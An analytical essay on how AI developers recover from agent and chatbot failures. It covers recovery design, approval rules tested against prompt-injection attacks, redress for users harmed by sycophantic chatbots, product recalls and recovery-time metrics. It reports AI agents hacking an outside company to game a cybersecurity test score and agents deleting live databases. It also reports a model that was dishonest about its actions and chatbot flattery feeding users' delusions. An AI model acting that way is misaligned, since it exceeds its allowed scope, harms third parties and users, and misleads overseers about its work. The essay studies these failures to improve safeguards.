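If a sandbox blocks an agent's attempt, there is usually nothing to undo, but some of the incidents reached other organisations. In the Hugging Face incident, which Altman called the most severe, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI can retrain or withdraw those agents, but doing so won't undo what they learned or altered on the other company's computers.

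### Designing for recovery

In both the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club incidents, a single command deleted the database and the backups that its owner could see. Grigorev had never fully tested restoring from a backup before the accident. He now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automated process also builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works.

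Delaying a deletion also gives people time to notice it. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab had earlier described code that skipped the delay if a setting was off or certain information was missing. Since the incident, Railway has applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and has also delayed the deletion of backups. This adds no approval step, but it means paying to store the data for two more days. An email system could likewise hold an agent's messages for ten minutes so that people could cancel them.

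Staging environments let an agent make mistakes on a copy. Fortune reports that after Lemkin's loss, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and built a mode in which the agent can only plan. But PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it deleted the live data, so separation protects live data only if the agent's permissions don't extend to it. Crane says every Railway token effectively had full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's design made it easy to create one with more access than the work required.

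A developer can also make an agent ask before taking certain actions. Waghmare and Sufi tested such rules on 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 29 runs, an attacker's hidden instructions had succeeded and the researchers could link the attack to a particular action. They counted how often each rule would have paused that action, and how often it would have interrupted the agent in 1,209 harmless runs.

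| When the agent must ask | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Before actions that it can't exactly reverse, or that might leak data it has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule caught 11 more attacks than the second with only nine more approval requests, which is a worthwhile trade-off on these figures. It caught all 11 because it treated visiting a web page as a way for data to leak out. The rule would still have produced about 1.6 requests per harmless run, and only 119 of those runs both succeeded and needed no approval. Because the runs were recordings, nobody answered the requests, so the experiment doesn't show how many attacks a person would have stopped.

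Grigorev's accident suggests that some people would have approved the harmful action if asked. He read the agent's proposal to run the destroy command and thought it made sense, so he would probably have approved a request that showed only the command. A list of what the command would delete, including the live database, would have given him a better chance of noticing the problem. People who receive many routine requests may also stop reading them carefully.

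Deciding which actions an agent can reverse is harder than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents use. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings suggested by an AI model. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, and in 67 the tool's actions were rated harder to undo. Some of the disagreement was about whether to consider that people might see a change before anyone reverses it.

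Recovery also needs an action log that the agent cannot edit. Lemkin's experience shows why an agent's own account is not enough, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was dishonest about its actions. A useful log records each tool call, its inputs, its result and the state before the call. Without that earlier state, investigators can learn what the agent did but may be unable to reverse it.

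These protections take money and time. Grigorev bought faster support on the night of the accident, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. He has also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews and runs every plan himself, which gives up much of the convenience of using an agent. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a similar trade-off in remarks quoted by Pearl, saying that a model has to stay within the scope of its task without becoming lazy when it meets an obstacle.

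Asking only before the least reversible actions would reduce interruptions, but perhaps not by much. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list has 203 tools that do more than read information, and 115 of them are in the most restrictive class, which includes every tool meant to send content to outsiders.

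## What is owed to people harmed before the fix?

When an agent deletes a database, the owner can see what is missing. People harmed by a chatbot may not realise it, and the developer may not know who they are. Some of the harm is latent, meaning it has begun or become likely but is not yet visible. Someone who stops taking a medicine in April because a chatbot praised the decision may fall ill in June, after the developer has replaced the model.

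Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died by suicide in April. His parents sued OpenAI in late August, a few weeks after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. A list of ChatGPT's known faults that spring might have included the late April update that made it flatter users, and the rollback of that update, but not his case.

### Nearly 50 crises

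In November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the *New York Times* knew of almost 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The article does not explain how the reporters found these cases, and their interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees were about the company's decisions. For a follow-up in January 2026, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the newspaper, according to the summary *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*. Many mentioned benefits, such as help understanding a diagnosis, and more than 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. By then the newspaper's own count of ChatGPT cases had passed 50.

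We can't calculate a reliable rate from these cases. Fifty among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be one in 16 million, which is almost certainly far too low, because a newspaper hears about only some crises, probably the most dramatic ones. The cases also don't prove that chatbots caused the crises. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood with or without a chatbot, and someone who is becoming unwell may start talking to one more. The conversation may have brought on the crisis, made it worse, or made no difference.

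Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic count in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, looking for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026. They then read the matching notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. In 28 patients, or 0.013%, they found that using a chatbot had made psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in three previously healthy people.

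That is still not a rate of harm among users. Many of the patients may never have used a chatbot, and clinicians who don't ask about chatbots won't write about them. Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the notes after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but by then more people were using chatbots and more clinicians had heard of the problem. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation. They also find their figure consistent with OpenAI's 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the comparison is weak because their figure counts patients over more than three years and OpenAI's counts users in a single week.

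Chat logs can reveal more about an individual case, because a reader can see who first raised an idea and whether the chatbot challenged it. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals from 31 countries. People choose to submit these accounts, so they are no more representative than the newspaper's cases. Researchers who analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people found that the chatbot kept a delusion going after the user had started it. The companies hold most of the other logs.

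### OpenAI's defence and the lawsuits

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to OpenAI, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. In another part of the filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT.

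OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family's complaint quoted his chats selectively. But after the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Both claims could be true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give a dangerous answer later, so the number of referrals doesn't show how the conversation affected him.

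At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge brought together 13 cases against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that they expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). A separate wrongful death case is going ahead in federal court after a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment on the grounds that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances (*An update on our mental health-related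 work*, 2026).

The families mostly allege negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a manufacturer is responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which this rule would not apply. The families reply that they object to design choices, such as encouraging emotional intimacy. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear which side will win, since courts have typically treated software as a service. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

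Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its product was safe. This charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, so the states may not have to prove what caused each person's crisis. A win would not necessarily compensate the people harmed.

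### Images that outlast the fault

With Grok, the harmful output itself remained. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images from that period were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

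The second estimate rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group did not examine the users' requests, so the 3 million also includes pictures that Grok generated from text alone.

On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's public image generation to paying subscribers. A few days later it announced that it had blocked everyone from using Grok on X to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. These restrictions were containment, since they could reduce new images but did nothing about the old ones. When the campaign group checked on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still public on X.

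A platform can delete a post and then use a digital fingerprint of the image to look for copies. This works well for identical copies on the same platform but less well for altered versions, and it cannot reach a copy on someone's phone. Since May 2026 a US law, the Take It Down Act, has given platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, but the person pictured has to know about the image before making a request.

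X could find those people more easily than OpenAI can find someone with a delusion. Users often made their requests in reply to the victim's own post, so the altered picture was linked to her account. X could have used those links to warn her and offer to remove every copy it found, without waiting for her to complain.

### What Australia did about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long redress can take even when the records are good. Robodebt was an automated rule, not a learned model. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency.

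Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. The rule would assign them A$1,000 of income for every fortnight of the year, including those without work, so they could appear to have under-reported their income and be told they owed money. People in this position had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

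The government stopped relying solely on this averaging in November 2019, as a legal challenge succeeded. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It announced refunds in May 2020. Officials could identify most of those affected from their own records, which showed who had received a debt notice and how much they had paid.

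Refunds did not compensate people for the time they had gone without the money, or for the harm the demands had caused them. In late 2020, the government agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action. A royal commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence, then spent almost a year establishing how the scheme had started and why officials had kept it going despite legal doubts. It heard from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In September 2025, nearly six years after the averaging stopped, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

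OpenAI has no equivalent list of debts, so it can't look up how much it owes someone harmed by a conversation. An inquiry would be easier to copy, because it mainly requires access to internal documents and to the people who made the decisions. Lawsuits can provide some of this access through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, but a settlement may keep most of that evidence private.

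### How a product recall works

Medicines, medical devices and vehicles already on the market also injure people, and their makers have an established way to respond. The table lists the usual steps in the United States.

| Step | Medicines | Medical devices | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Batch numbers lead to wholesalers and pharmacies, whose records may identify patients | Makers of certain implants must be able to trace each one to a patient, unless the patient refuses | Vehicle numbers and registrations lead to owners |
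| Notice | Letters to sellers, and a public warning if the danger is serious | Letters to hospitals and doctors, who contact patients | A letter to each owner, with a second one later if no repair is ready |
| Remedy | Stop using the medicine and return or replace it | Repair or remove the device, or monitor the patient | Free repair, replacement or a refund |
| Check of completion | The maker contacts some or all recipients to confirm that they acted | The same | The maker reports how many vehicles it has repaired, and the regulator can investigate whether the repair works |

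The remedy for medical devices is the closest to what a chatbot's users might need. If removing a faulty implant is riskier than leaving it in, doctors may monitor the patient for signs of trouble, but the maker still has to tell them what to watch for.

A recall doesn't always come with a repair. In November 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed two recalls on the same day, each covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the notice. The other concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. This happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Waymo had no fix, so it kept its cars off freeways. California had banned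 robotaxis from freeways days before the recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

An earlier Waymo recall shows why somebody has to check the remedy. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 cars because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. It said all of them had received the corrective software by 17 November. A year later the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November, so Waymo could have installed the update on every car without correcting the behaviour.

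### Could a developer recall a conversation?

The first difficulty would be finding the people who were harmed. OpenAI could probably identify most of the accounts that used its April 2025 update, because the update was live for only a few days. Most of those users came to no harm, so OpenAI would have to search their conversations to find the ones who did. Some users will have deleted their conversations, and people can use ChatGPT without an account. When a chatbot runs inside another company's app, the chatbot's developer may know only which company it is, not who the users are.

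Searching conversations to find people at risk also reduces users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two users who object to outside reviewers reading conversations without consent. Recall rules for implants let patients withhold their details, and a developer could likewise let users opt out of such searches in advance. Those who opted out would receive only general warnings.

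Some of the people harmed are not users. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Altman apologised to the community because OpenAI had flagged the alleged shooter's account but had not alerted the police. Searching user accounts would not identify the victims.

OpenAI explained the April rollback in public posts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) asks how the company informed the people who had received the faulty answers. A blog post is weak notice because the people most affected may never read it. For example, someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a secret to them alone has little reason to look up its release notes.

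Individual notices can go to many people who were not harmed. Suppose an update harmed 0.1% of 500 million users, and software searching all users' chats found 90% of those people but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The developer would send notices to 450,000 people it had harmed and about 5 million it had not. The notice itself could also be dangerous for some recipients. A man who thinks he is under surveillance would learn that a company had analysed his private conversations. A message about suicide could distress someone who was recovering, or reveal their state of mind to whoever shares their phone.

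A message to everyone who used the faulty version would avoid singling people out. It could give the dates, describe the fault plainly, and suggest rechecking any medical, financial or family decision the chatbot encouraged. It should also offer a way to reach a human. A doctor would be a better messenger for people at serious risk, but the developer rarely knows who their doctor is. In February 2026 OpenAI announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify when the user might need support. If users agreed, the same contact could help deliver a difficult notice about the fault.

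No single remedy suits everyone harmed by a model. Anthropic could reset usage limits for every Claude Code subscriber because they had all lost much the same thing, but people harmed by a sycophantic chatbot may have lost a job, a marriage or their health. A developer can correct a specific piece of false advice, give the user or their doctor a full transcript, and pay for a clinician's assessment. Compensation for larger losses would need a claims process or a court, since someone has to judge what the chatbot contributed.

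The last step, checking completion, would be only partly possible. Software can count how many people opened a notice or asked for help, but these counts don't show whether anyone recovered. Independent researchers could follow a sample of volunteers for several months. Bergson and colleagues want studies that include chat logs, and recommend that clinicians routinely ask psychiatric patients about their use of AI. Asking patients might also reach people who ignore a company's message.

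### How far should responsibility go?

Developers can reasonably argue that they cannot be answerable for every later effect of a conversation. People bring their own illnesses, quarrels and plans to a chatbot, and the same encouraging answer can help one person and harm another. A company that had to pay whenever a user later came to harm might make its chatbot refuse to discuss distress. That could hurt people who have no one else to talk to, including those who can't afford a therapist. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine's use was unforeseeable draws on an ordinary legal limit, since courts usually hold people responsible only for kinds of harm they could have expected.

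But Gretchen Krueger, who in 2020 tested how OpenAI's technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her remark makes it harder to argue that nobody could have predicted that a vulnerable person would use the product this way, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

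The argument is much stronger against paying compensation than against giving notice. A court needs evidence of what happened to a particular person and why before it can award damages, whereas a developer can warn people once it knows they were exposed to a fault that could hurt them. Waymo recalled its cars although nobody had been injured in a closed lane, and the recall did not require it to accept blame for every later accident. A developer may worry that plaintiffs will quote its warning in court. Lawmakers could reduce that worry by limiting the use of such notices as evidence of fault, as US courts already do with repairs a company makes after an accident.

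Developers should preserve records even before they issue the warning. Someone who falls ill in June may need to know exactly what a chatbot told them in April, and they cannot find out once the conversation has been deleted. A developer that discovers a serious fault could pause routine deletion of the affected conversations and offer each user a copy, while still deleting the chats of users who ask.

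## Can time to recovery be measured, and what does the number mean?

Companies often summarise how well they handle incidents with mean time to recovery (MTTR), the average duration of a set of incidents. Many reliability engineers distrust it even for ordinary outages, where a team can usually tell to the minute when the errors began. With a behavioural failure, people can disagree about when it started and ended, and the longest failures may be missing from the average because nobody has found them.

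### An average that fits none of the incidents

Suppose a team had ten incidents in one month. Nine took about ten minutes each and one took six hours, so the MTTR for that month is about 45 minutes. Great Circle (2026), an incident management consultancy, uses this example to show that the average can be far from the length of every incident in it. If the six-hour incident had happened a few days later and fallen in the next month, the first month's MTTR would have been about ten minutes, although the team would have worked no differently.

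Real incident records look much like this. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) holds more than 10,000 public incident reports from about 600 organisations, from two-person start-ups to very large companies. When its founder, Courtney Nash, plotted the durations, every company's incidents were mostly short, with a long tail of much longer ones. Fenton notes in *How to measure DevOps mean time to recovery (MTTR)* that most ended within two hours. In such data, a few extreme incidents largely determine the mean.

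Davidovič (2021), an engineer at Google, tested whether a known improvement would show up in MTTR. He took incident records from three companies, split each record at random into two groups, shortened the incidents in one group, and compared the averages. He repeated this many times with different splits, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. According to the results quoted in Arnott's *What are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, MTTR appeared to get worse in 38% of the simulations for company A, 40% for company B and 20% for company C. Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022) lists 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents for the three companies, so the misleading result was least common for the company with the most data.

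Davidovič also compared groups of incidents without shortening any of them. Many of those simulations still showed MTTR getting much shorter or much longer. A manager who had just bought a new tool could easily have credited it with a drop that was due to chance.

Nash repeated the first experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) reports that MTTR went up about a third of the time even though half of the incidents had become shorter. For a later talk, Nash simulated a hypothetical product that shortened every incident by 10%. At most companies, the measured change varied too much to base a decision on. One company with thousands of incidents came closer to a usable result, but even its figures were sometimes wrong.

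A rough calculation shows why it takes thousands of incidents. Suppose a service's median incident lasts 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts at least 600 minutes. If the durations follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for long-tailed data, their mean is about 69 minutes and their standard deviation about 142. The team would need about 6,000 incidents from before the change and 6,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in the mean, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 25 incidents a month, each set would take 20 years to collect.

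Even that may be optimistic. Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, believes that incident durations follow a power law, in which extremely long incidents are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. In the post *MTTR*, Hochstein drew invented incidents from a single power-law distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes and averaged them in batches of 25, one for each imaginary month. The average was under 5 minutes for two months, rose to about 12 in the third, fell steadily until the eighth, stayed low until the eleventh, and then shot up. These changes were random, though anyone reading the chart would have looked for causes. The average was also below the true mean for 11 months, because the rare, long incidents that raise the mean had not yet come up. The example doesn't show that real incidents follow a power law, and Hochstein encourages readers to check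 their own data.

### Long incidents are not always bad ones

Even an exact average recovery time would not measure how much damage the incidents did. In about 7,000 incidents with severity ratings, Nash found no correlation between severity and duration, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. One of the longest incidents lasted 116 hours at the video company Wistia, which had been updating some logs and was not very worried about it. The ratings are coarse because they mostly come from companies' own status pages, so a finer scale might show some relationship.

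Cloudflare's record for 2025 also suggests that length is a poor guide to severity. Hochstein's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) examined 591 incidents from the company's status page, excluding billing problems, one of which stayed open for 223 days. The longest minor incident lasted about 18 days, the longest major one about six days, and the longest critical one, the outage of 18 November, about 7 hours and 40 minutes. Hochstein put the durations on a control chart, which shows how much a stable process should vary, and several were well above the upper limit. He warns that he was new to the method and could not tell how closely the status page matched what customers experienced.

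In its review, Cloudflare put the November outage at about two hours and ten minutes. Using the status page's figure instead would raise the MTTR of its November and December outages from 78 minutes to about four hours. Either figure could be reasonable, because an incident can stay open on a status page after most customers have their service back, but two companies' MTTRs wouldn't be comparable if each company used a different one.

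MTTR becomes even less reliable when managers set a target for it. Great Circle warns that engineers will close incidents early or skip the slow work of checking that a repair holds. Incident counts have a similar weakness. A company that trains its staff to report problems will usually record more incidents in the following months, and a manager who demands fewer may only get people to stop reporting them.

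MTTR is still in use despite all this. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), a podcast episode recorded at a conference of reliability engineers, the two guests complain that a keynote speaker had just brought it back. Alexander objects that a company may have had one incident that lasted three weeks and hardly affected its business, and another that did serious damage in ten minutes.

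### Why users meet longer outages than the average

The team with ten incidents had 450 minutes of downtime, 360 of them from a single outage. If people arrive at a steady rate, 80% of those who find the service down will arrive during that outage, which lasted eight times as long as the average recovery time of 45 minutes.

This is an example of the inspection paradox. Brooker, in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, applies it to MTTR. An operator counts each outage once, but a long outage affects more people, and may affect the same person several times. Let X be the length of an outage and E[X] its average, which is the MTTR. For someone who arrives at a random moment of downtime, two other averages matter:

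- the full length of the outage they meet, E[X²]/E[X]
- the time they still have to wait, E[X²]/(2E[X]), which is half as long because people arrive, on average, halfway through

For the ten incidents, E[X²] is (9 × 10² + 360²)/10, or 13,050. Dividing by the mean of 45 minutes gives an expected full length of 290 minutes, and the expected remaining wait is half that, or 145 minutes.

Brooker's own example, again with a log-normal distribution, has a median of 30 minutes, a 99th percentile of 600 minutes and an MTTR of about 69 minutes. Brooker says customers experience a mean time to recovery of around six hours, but the formula printed in the post gives about three. Six hours is the mean full length of the outage a customer encounters. Three hours is the mean wait remaining when the customer encounters it, which is also what the post's simulation code measures. On either measure, customers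 have good reason to think outages last much longer than the operator reports.

The gap grows with the variation between incidents, so a few very long incidents can make it large. Brooker objects to trimmed averages because they leave out the extremes, which are the outages that affect customers most. A median has the same drawback.

A fault in a chatbot may affect the same people day after day. Someone who uses the chatbot daily would encounter a four-day fault about four times and a four-month fault about 120 times. During an outage, they would at least know that something was wrong and could wait or go elsewhere.

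### Three durations for one failure

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o to an earlier version that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found was also sycophantic. OpenAI's recovery took two days, five days or more than four months, depending on what counts as the failure.

| The clock starts | The clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recognises the problem, 27 April | The rollback finishes, 29 April | About 2 days |
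| OpenAI begins releasing the update, 24 April | The rollback finishes, 29 April | About 5 days |
| OpenAI releases the earlier sycophantic version, 27 March | GPT-5 replaces it as the default, 7 August | 133 days |

The two-day figure measures how fast OpenAI responded once it knew. The five-day figure adds the time it took to find out, which matters more to people using ChatGPT that weekend. The 133-day figure applies if the failure is sycophancy itself, whichever version produced it, and seems best for judging how long users were at risk.

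Even 133 days may be too short. GPT-4o remained an option for some people, who used it until 13 February 2026, which would make the total 323 days. Versions from before March may also have been sycophantic, so the failure may have started earlier. GPT-5 still flattered some users, so on a strict definition the failure has never ended. To get a definite duration, a developer has to set a limit for the behaviour and count the days on which the model exceeded it.

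The two-day clock would also have been a bad basis for a target. Staff trying to keep their MTTR low would have had an incentive to close the incident as soon as the rollback finished, without testing the version they had restored.

The number of incidents can also be unclear. Anthropic traced the decline in Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes, which lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. The MTTR is about 18 days if these count as three incidents, but 47 days if they count as one, lasting from 4 March to 20 April. Engineers have reason to count three, since each change had its own cause and repair. Users saw only that the product had become worse, with a break of a few days in April.

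### Better detection can make the average worse

Suppose a developer has dealt with three behavioural failures this year, lasting 2, 3 and 4 days, so its MTTR is 3 days. It then improves its monitoring and finds a fourth failure, which began 180 days ago. Engineers contain it the day they find it, which makes users safer but raises the MTTR to (2 + 3 + 4 + 180)/4, or about 47 days. That is almost 16 times the 3 days the developer could have kept reporting if it had not improved its monitoring.

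Reporting the median would avoid the jump, since it rises only from 3 days to 3.5. But the median would also be 3.5 if the fourth failure had lasted 5 days, so a reader could not tell that one failure had gone unnoticed for six months. Measuring from when a failure is recognised is worse, because the fourth failure would then count as less than a day, and finding it would probably lower the average.

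Cyentia, a security research firm, points out that the average time to fix software vulnerabilities leaves out those that are still open. Voicu and Fouque suggest survival analysis, which estimates the share of problems still open after a given time. Suppose a developer knows of five behavioural failures. It contained three after 2, 3 and 4 days, and the other two are still going after 10 and 60 days. The MTTR of the contained failures is 3 days. A survival analysis includes all five and shows that 40% were still open after four days. It cannot include failures that nobody has found, so a developer with poor monitoring would still look good.

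The average time to recovery can also rise because a team has become better at prevention. Surfing Complexity argues that the more reliable a system is, the stranger its remaining failures will be, and that the time to resolve them may depend on whether someone with the right knowledge happens to be around. The same could happen with AI models if pre-release tests catch the crude faults, because the faults that reach users will tend to be subtle and take longer to recognise.

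### Where durations are still useful

Most of the criticism is aimed at averages and targets and does not apply to a careful timeline of one incident. Great Circle compares the work to a fire department's. Well-run departments set targets for how quickly a dispatcher alerts a crew, how quickly the crew leaves the station, and how long the drive takes. These steps are similar from one call to the next, and departments can shorten them by hiring dispatchers or building stations. They set no target for putting out the fire, because a warehouse fire takes longer to extinguish than one in a rubbish bin.

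An AI developer can divide its timeline in the same way. For the April update, OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem, contained it the same day and finished the rollback two days later. It is reasonable to set a target for the time from recognition to first containment, because that depends mostly on whether someone with the authority to act is on duty and whether the tools are ready. A target for the rollback would be riskier, since rushing one can cause new problems. A target for finding the cause would make little sense.

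Detection delay should have its own entry, along with the evidence for the start date. In the example of the four failures, a reader would then see a 180-day delay followed by containment on the day of detection. An average of 47 days would hide both the poor monitoring and the quick response.

Researchers can also use recovery times to compare large groups of teams. DORA, a research programme that studies how organisations build and deliver software, asks survey respondents how long it generally takes to restore service after an incident, with six ranges to choose from, from less than an hour to more than six months. Fenton defends this use of recovery time because most people can pick the right range from memory, and because the researchers want to find groups of teams and see which practices go with good results, rather than tell whether one team improved last month. Harvey reports in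 *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* that teams that do well on recovery time tend to do well on DORA's other measures too, including how often they release changes and how often those changes fail.

The broad ranges would resolve only part of the disagreement about GPT-4o. Two days and five days both fall between a day and a week, but 133 days falls between one and six months. Harvey says the measures suit teams that build large language models as well as teams that build banking apps. That is plausible when they measure how well a team releases and reverses changes. But *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that DORA narrowed its definition in 2023 to count only recovery from a change that impairs the service, so a power cut at a data centre does not affect the figure. The current wording also requires that the failed change needed immediate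 intervention. The April update meets that definition, but the March version probably does not, because OpenAI decided to keep it.

Harvey also warns against comparing very different applications and against turning the measures into goals. A phone app and an old mainframe system will have different recovery times however good their teams are, and so will a chatbot's sycophancy and a coding assistant's lost memory.

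Averages are more useful when there are many incidents. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers took an average of 1.12 time units to mitigate them, compared with 0.65 for other cloud services. Microsoft does not disclose how long a unit is. With that many incidents, a difference of 72% is unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to the fact that people reported a larger share of the AI incidents, which then often had to move between teams. A developer with three or four serious behavioural failures a year has too few for this kind of analysis. It would do better to follow Fenton's advice and show each duration separately in a short table.

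### Counting cases instead of days

To estimate the harm from a behavioural failure, a developer needs to know how many people or conversations it reached, how often the model misbehaved in them, and how bad the results were. A rough measure multiplies the three:

harm = exposure × rate × severity

Exposure is the number of conversations with the faulty version, rate is the share in which the fault appeared, and severity is a weight for how bad each case was. Exposure partly reflects duration, since a fault that lasts longer usually reaches more conversations.

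The following two failures are invented. Both affect a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day.

| | Excessive praise | Dangerous medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 days | 130 days |
| Total conversations | 500 million | 13 billion |
| Rate | 10% | 1 in a million |
| Cases | 50 million | 13,000 |
| Severity of a typical case | Mild | Grave |

The medical failure lasted 26 times as long, but the excessive praise produced about 3,850 times as many cases. The medical failure is therefore worse only if one grave case counts for more than about 3,850 mild ones. If a mild case is a cover letter that got more praise than it deserved, and a grave case is a person who stopped taking a medicine they needed, most people would probably agree that the grave case counts for more than that, but they would find it harder to say whether it counts for 5,000 mild ones or 5 million.

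That number can't be measured, because it is a judgement about values. Some people would refuse to trade a death against any number of bad compliments. The mild cases will also vary, since the same praise might persuade one person in 100,000 to give up a job, which would be 500 people in 50 million cases. A developer can avoid false precision by publishing the number of cases at each level of severity, without adding them together. It should also define the levels before an incident, because afterwards it will have an interest in calling the harm mild.

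The rate can be very uncertain for rare behaviour. If reviewers checked 3 million of the 13 billion conversations and found three grave cases, the best estimate would be 13,000 in all. But with only three cases, a 95% range would run from about 2,700 to 38,000, even if the reviewers had made no mistakes.

One person can also account for many conversations. If each person affected by the medical failure had 50 conversations in which the model repeated its advice, the 13,000 cases would involve 260 people. For a fault like flattery, which can build up over weeks, a developer should also count the people affected and record how many encountered it repeatedly.

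The rate also needs a baseline, because some cases would have occurred anyway. To estimate what a faulty version added, a developer would subtract the rate under a comparable version without the fault. Every version is somewhat sycophantic, so for sycophancy the developer could subtract the agreed limit instead.

Despite these problems, counting cases shows the benefit of partial measures, which duration alone can miss. Suppose the developer in the first example had changed the system prompt after three days, reducing excessive praise from 10% of conversations to 4%, and finished its rollback two days later. The failure would still have lasted five days, but with 38 million cases instead of 50 million. If the developer had first released the update to only 1% of users and found the problem there, there would have been 500,000 cases over the same five days.

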